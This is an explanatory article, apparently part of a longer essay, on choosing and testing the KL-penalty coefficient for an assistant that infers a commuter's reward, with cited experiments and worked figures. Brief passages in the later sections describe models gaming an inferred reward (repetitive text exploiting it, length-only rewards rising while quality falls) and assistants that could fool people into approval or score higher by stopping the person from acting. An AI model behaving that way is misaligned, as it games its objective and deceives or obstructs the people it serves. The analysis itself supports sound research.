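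Readers of Cohen and colleagues' work raised a similar objection in a LessWrong discussion, also titled *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*. One commented that the plan works until someone wants an AI to do something they couldn't do themselves. Another argued that rewards can generalise further than behaviour, since a person may be sure they want to arrive safely, or to see malaria cured, even if the steps are unlike anything they would do. A third doubted this, arguing that where past rewards are a good guide to a new situation, past behaviour probably is too.

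The objection is less serious for an assistant that helps a commuter than for an agent meant to exceed human abilities. If a new express train starts running, a pessimistic assistant won't book it on its own, because under some plausible model the commuter would never take it. But the assistant can ask, and a single answer may settle the matter for years.

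## How can the assistant's coefficient be chosen and tested?

For an assistant, staying "as close to habit as the commuter does" can mean copying the commuter's policy, keeping the same KL divergence from the default (the same distance), or using the same coefficient. All three give the same behaviour in the task where the assistant watched the commuter, but they give different behaviour when the rewards change. The table gives the percentage of mornings on routes A, B and C for an assistant that knows the default and the new rewards.

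| Rewards of A, B and C | Same policy | Same distance | Same coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2 (original) | 51 / 26 / 23 | 51 / 26 / 23 | 51 / 26 / 23 |
| 0, 2, 4 (all doubled) | 51 / 26 / 23 | 51 / 26 / 23 | 17 / 24 / 59 |
| 0, 1, 0 (slow bus on C) | 51 / 26 / 23 | 51 / 46 / 3 | 64 / 32 / 4 |

When all the rewards double and the coefficient stays at 1, the distance from the default behaviour rises from 0.27 to 1.30 nats (the unit of KL divergence with natural logarithms). If the commuter really has twice as much at stake, the model predicts that they would depart this far themselves. But if only the assistant's estimate of the scale has doubled, the extra departure is a mistake.

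Matching the distance avoids that mistake, because the assistant acts the same way whatever the scale. The drawback is that the distance stays fixed even when the commuter has less to gain by leaving habit. With the slow bus, the commuter's own distance would fall to 0.09, but the assistant still uses 0.27, so it puts them on B on 46 per cent of mornings instead of 32.

In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation*, Feng, Gao and colleagues (2026) compared copying a language model's policy with carrying over the reward behind it. A small model trained on mathematics problems by reinforcement learning scored 51.3 per cent on a competition test, and a larger model scored 56.7 per cent. Training the larger model to copy the smaller one lowered its score to about 50 per cent. They also tried using the log ratio of the small model's probabilities after its training to those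 before as a reward, while penalising the larger model for departing from its own starting point. This raised the larger model's score to 63.1 per cent. The log ratio mostly reflected what the small model had learned, whereas copying its policy meant copying its limitations too.

### A fixed coefficient or a fixed budget

In a single task, a developer can get the same policy by setting either a coefficient or a KL budget (a limit on the distance from the person's default behaviour). Across several tasks, a fixed coefficient lets the assistant depart further from that default when there is more to gain, while a fixed budget sets the same limit for every task.

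Suppose the commuter has early meetings on half of their mornings, and rewards on those mornings are double the usual. A distance budget of 0.27 each morning gives an average reward of 1.09. A single coefficient of 1.61 uses the same average distance but gives an average reward of 1.14, because most of the departure from default behaviour happens on the mornings with meetings.

That advantage depends on the assistant knowing how much more the meetings matter. In the earlier example of the seat and the connection, the commuter's coefficient varied between situations, and the assistant got the relative stakes backwards. A separate budget for each situation limits the damage from such an error because the budgets don't depend on the relative stakes.

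Developers usually choose a fixed coefficient by trial. In the 2022 paper *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, people rated the model's responses poorly at coefficients of 0 and 2, and best at around 0.01 to 0.02. These values don't carry over to a reward with a different scale. Feng and colleagues had this problem with their log ratio, whose scale depends on the coefficient used to train the small model. Nobody can recover that coefficient from the model's probabilities, and the best fixed coefficient differed between pairs of models.

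To hold a target distance instead, a developer can use a controller that keeps adjusting the coefficient. *Is Reinforcement Learning (Not) for Natural Language Processing* (2022) gives a common rule:

new coefficient = old coefficient · (1 + K · e)

where e is the gap between the current and target distances, divided by the target and limited to between −0.2 and 0.2. With the paper's usual K of 0.2, the coefficient changes by at most 4 per cent per update. If the commuter's rewards double and the target is 0.27, the coefficient has to rise from 1 to 2. It reaches 1.87 after sixteen updates, provided the policy settles after each one, and then approaches 2 in smaller steps.

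*Pixelis* (2026) uses a controller that also responds to the accumulated error and to how fast the error is changing. Its target range for the divergence per token is 0.10 to 0.20, and the paper reports that the controller settles faster and overshoots less than a simple proportional rule.

A controller can also react too late. In one experiment in *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Advantage-Induced Policy Alignment* (2023), the reward began to fall midway through training because the model had moved so far from its starting point that the KL penalty dominated the objective. Some developers add a hard limit on divergence. *Dynamic Multi-Reward Weighting for Multi-Style Controllable Generation* (2024) used an adaptive coefficient but discarded any run with a final divergence above 20, because larger values tended to come with repetitive text that exploited the reward.

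Feng and colleagues used a controller that adjusts the coefficient without a target distance. It raises the coefficient by 1 per cent when the inferred reward of the model's likely tokens is positive on average, and lowers it by 1 per cent when that average is negative. This keeps the model from optimising for the inferred reward without limit. They had found that a higher inferred reward sometimes came with lower accuracy on the test problems.

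No published experiment seems to directly compare a fixed coefficient with a fixed budget. Both also need a fixed default. Suppose a matching assistant treats its own recent choices as the commuter's new habits, while keeping the same inferred reward and coefficient. Each update adds 1 to the effective k, so after three updates the assistant acts as if k were 4. A budget doesn't prevent this drift, because the assistant measures each distance from a default that has already moved.

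### A coefficient for each situation

*Train Once, Get a Family* (2023) shows that setting a separate KL limit for each situation leads to a separate coefficient for each. The paper studies offline reinforcement learning, where a program learns from a fixed set of records and can't try anything out.

Luo, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Trust Bellman Updates*, trained a neural network to set these coefficients. The coefficient rises in situations where the new policy makes the recorded actions too unlikely, and falls where it keeps them likely enough. The threshold for "likely enough" is strict at first and loosens during training. Adding this method to a standard algorithm raised its average score from 85.9 to 94.9 on twelve simulated movement tasks and from 49.0 to 67.8 on six mazes.

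Part of this gain came from applying the penalty only to the better actions in the recorded data, although a version with one fixed coefficient also did worse. If the penalty applied to every recorded action, the method could keep the policy close to poor ones. An assistant that applied the penalty to all of the commuter's habits would likewise preserve the bad ones as strongly as the good ones.

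Distance from the records can also be a poor measure of risk. Guo, Shao and Geng (2022), in *Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Pessimism-Modulated Dynamics Belief*, point out that a program may be unable to predict an action's outcome even when all the possible outcomes are much the same. If the commuter has never used a new station entrance, but every exit from it leads to the same street, the assistant has no reason to avoid that entrance.

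### Changing the strength without retraining

A developer can test several coefficients on one trained model with the mixture formula of Liu and colleagues. For each token, the developer multiplies the tuned model's log-probabilities by k and the reference model's by 1 − k, adds them, and rescales the result into probabilities. Running two models doubles the time and memory needed. Averaging the models' internal weights needs less of both but gave worse results.

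They tested the approximation on summaries of online posts. The tuned model had a coefficient of 0.1, and mixing imitated coefficients from 0.2 down to 0.01. A larger language model judged the summaries produced by mixing and those from models retrained at each coefficient. The win rates agreed well, even for k above 1, and both methods showed that 0.1 was too high. They also measured how often a model gave the response people preferred a higher probability than the one they rejected. On this measure, the gap between mixing and retraining widened as k rose above 1.

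Mixing also helped them find a more conservative setting for the chat model Zephyr-7b. On general questions, k = 0.5 scored almost as well as k = 1, so they retrained the model with the coefficient doubled. The retrained model kept nearly the same score and did better on mathematics.

Mixing can fail when k is above 1. For example, suppose the commuter habitually chooses between a bus, worth 1, and the station with equal probability. At the station, they habitually take a slow train worth 0 nine times in ten, and otherwise a fast train worth 3. With a coefficient of 1, they go to the station on 52 per cent of mornings. At k = 2, mixing one step at a time raises this to only 53 per cent, but the exact policy goes there on 85 per cent. The mixture uses a value for the station based on taking the fast train 69 per cent of the time, while an assistant with k = 2 would take it 98 per cent of the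 time. At k = 0.5 the error is smaller, with 51 per cent for the mixture and 45 per cent for the exact policy.

Liu and colleagues suggest using mixing to find promising values, then retraining only at those values. The same approach would suit an assistant that plans several steps ahead.

### Estimating the person's coefficient

Based on the model, a developer could choose k by first estimating the person's coefficient on tasks with a known reward. The developer then starts the assistant at k = 1 and raises k in steps, measuring the outcome after each step with a signal that was not used to infer the reward. The developer stops raising k when outcomes stop improving.

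The commuter's coefficient, λ_H, can be estimated from the log ratio of their policy to their default, which should rise linearly with the known reward, with a slope of 1/λ_H. With N observations and a known default, the standard error of the slope is about 1/√(N·Var(r)). Fifty mornings give a standard error of 0.17, so if the true coefficient is 1, the estimate of λ_H will usually fall between 0.75 and 1.5.

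This step can reveal a very bad estimate of the default. If the assistant assumes a uniform default, the fitted slope is −0.42, which would mean the commuter prefers worse journeys. A smaller error would give a wrong but plausible coefficient, so the step could miss it. The step also can't show whether the coefficient reflects effort, hidden knowledge or a bad model, or whether it carries over to other tasks. Ghosal and colleagues' successful calibration was within one kind of task.

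The estimate also depends on what the developer wants the model to reproduce. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) studies an assistant that helps people build houses in the video game Minecraft. The person can see a plan of the house, but the assistant has to infer it from what the person builds. To train the assistant, the researchers needed a simulated person, and one option was Jacob and colleagues' combination of imitation and search. The *AssistanceZero* researchers tried this with three search constants. A higher constant keeps the simulated person closer to the imitation.

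| Search constant | Prediction error (lower is better) | House completed after 5 minutes | After 10 minutes | After 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.28 | 60% | 82% | 92% |
| 30 | 1.98 | 44% | 75% | 91% |
| 50 | 1.91 | 36% | 65% | 88% |
| Real people | – | 42% | 80% | 95% |

A coefficient of 50 predicted individual actions best, but the simulated person then built too slowly. Laidlaw and colleagues chose 30, which predicted individual actions slightly less well but matched people's overall pace more closely. A developer who fitted the coefficient only to individual actions would have chosen 50.

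The choice of human model also affected how well the assistants performed. Laidlaw and colleagues trained one assistant with each of eight human models, then tested each assistant with all eight. Assistants trained with the three models that combined imitation and search generally did best, and those trained with the two models that only pursued reward did worst. The tests may favour the assistants trained with combined models, since three of the eight models used for testing were also combined models.

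In a separate study, 16 people rated the chosen assistant 3.1 out of 5 for helpfulness, compared with 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate a human helper and 4.0 for an expert human. The chosen assistant had no penalty for departing from people's building habits, so the study supports modelling people accurately but doesn't show which λ_A is best.

### Raising k in steps

At k = 1, agreement with the commuter on familiar routes can't confirm the inferred reward, because the errors cancel. It's better to compare the assistant's predictions with what the commuter does alone after a change. If the assistant expects the commuter to use C more once the slow bus replaces the train, but the commuter almost stops using it, the developer can see that the inferred rewards are wrong before raising k, which would make the problem worse.

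Above k = 1, judging each increase in k by average outcomes is slow. With the correct rewards, going from 1 to 1.5 raises the commuter's average from 0.73 to 1.08. An 80 per cent chance of detecting this increase at the usual 0.05 significance level requires about 86 mornings at each setting. The developer should switch between the settings at random, so that a change in the weather or timetable isn't mistaken for an effect of k.

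If the assistant doesn't know about the slow bus, the best k is 1.39, but it raises the average by only 0.014 compared with k = 1. Detecting that gain would take about 15,000 mornings at each setting. A developer who raises k only after a proven improvement would therefore stay at 1 and lose very little, while one who keeps raising it until harm is proven could go much too far.

The assistant can learn faster by recording the outcome of each journey separately. A single trip on C may reveal the slow bus, and the developer can then recalculate the average for any k. The developer can also use these records to estimate the covariance between true and inferred reward, which shows whether a small increase in k would help.

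### What the outcome measure can miss

The outcome measure has to be independent of the inferred reward. Liu and colleagues showed why by using a deliberately poor reward that depended only on a summary's length. As k rose, the model's summaries scored higher on this reward, but a separate judge rated them worse.

A person's feedback may contain the same errors as the reward inferred for them. For example, if the commuter is too optimistic about C and rates each plan before travelling, raising k would improve the ratings but make the journeys worse. Ratings given after the journey would help, provided the commuter notices the delays. Laidlaw and colleagues cite evidence that people can be fooled into approving of unhelpful actions. They also warn against measuring only what the assistant contributes, because the assistant could then score higher by stopping the person from acting.

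Rare harms are harder still to detect. Suppose each trip on C has a 1 in 200 chance of an accident that reduces reward by 400 units, which on average cancels C's advantage over A. At k = 2 the assistant takes C on 59 per cent of mornings, but there is a 74 per cent chance that a hundred mornings pass without an accident. The recorded average would then be about 1.42, although the true average is 0.24. Even 300 safe trips rule out only accident rates above about 1 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. For risks like this, the developer needs evidence from many other travellers, or a separate limit on how often the assistant may choose C.

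### Suggesting before acting

A developer can test a higher k more safely by having the assistant suggest actions before allowing it to take them. *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems* (De Peuter and Kaski, 2023) models a person who picks an action using the same formula as π_H, then decides whether to switch to the assistant's suggestion. The assistant infers the person's reward and biases together from their actions.

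Suppose the assistant always suggests C, and the commuter picks the better of two routes 88 per cent of the time when their rewards differ by 1. If C has the fast train, the commuter earns 1.95, almost as much as if the assistant chose for them. If C has the slow bus and the commuter knows it, they earn 0.29, slightly less than the 0.32 they would earn alone but more than the 0 they would earn if the assistant chose C for them.

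De Peuter and Kaski tested their assistant with simulated people. In one task, people chose which of 100 sights to visit in a day, and about half of them refused to add any sight more than 500 metres from their current route. After 18 interactions, people who received advice had significantly better plans than people whose assistants inferred a reward and then acted alone. An assistant that could both advise and act did better than those alternatives after only 8 interactions.

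In another task, people managed a shop's stock. They earned 123.7 on their own, 185.5 with advice, and 175.0 when the assistant could also act. Earnings were 165.6 with the best method in which the assistant watched them first and then took over, and 187.6 when an assistant that knew the true reward made every decision. In both tasks, inferring each person's bias worked better than assuming that everyone or no one had it.

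Suggestions take up the person's attention, so *More Than Irrational* (2025) subtracts a penalty whenever the assistant intervenes. Suggestions also protect the person only from mistakes the person can recognise. If the commuter wrongly believes that C is worth 2 when it is worth −1, they will follow the suggestion to take C on 96 per cent of mornings and earn −0.93, compared with 0.02 on their own.

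De Peuter and Kaski's assistant also became confident in a wrong reward, because the set of rewards it considered didn't include the true one. They did not test what happens when the model of the person's decisions is wrong.
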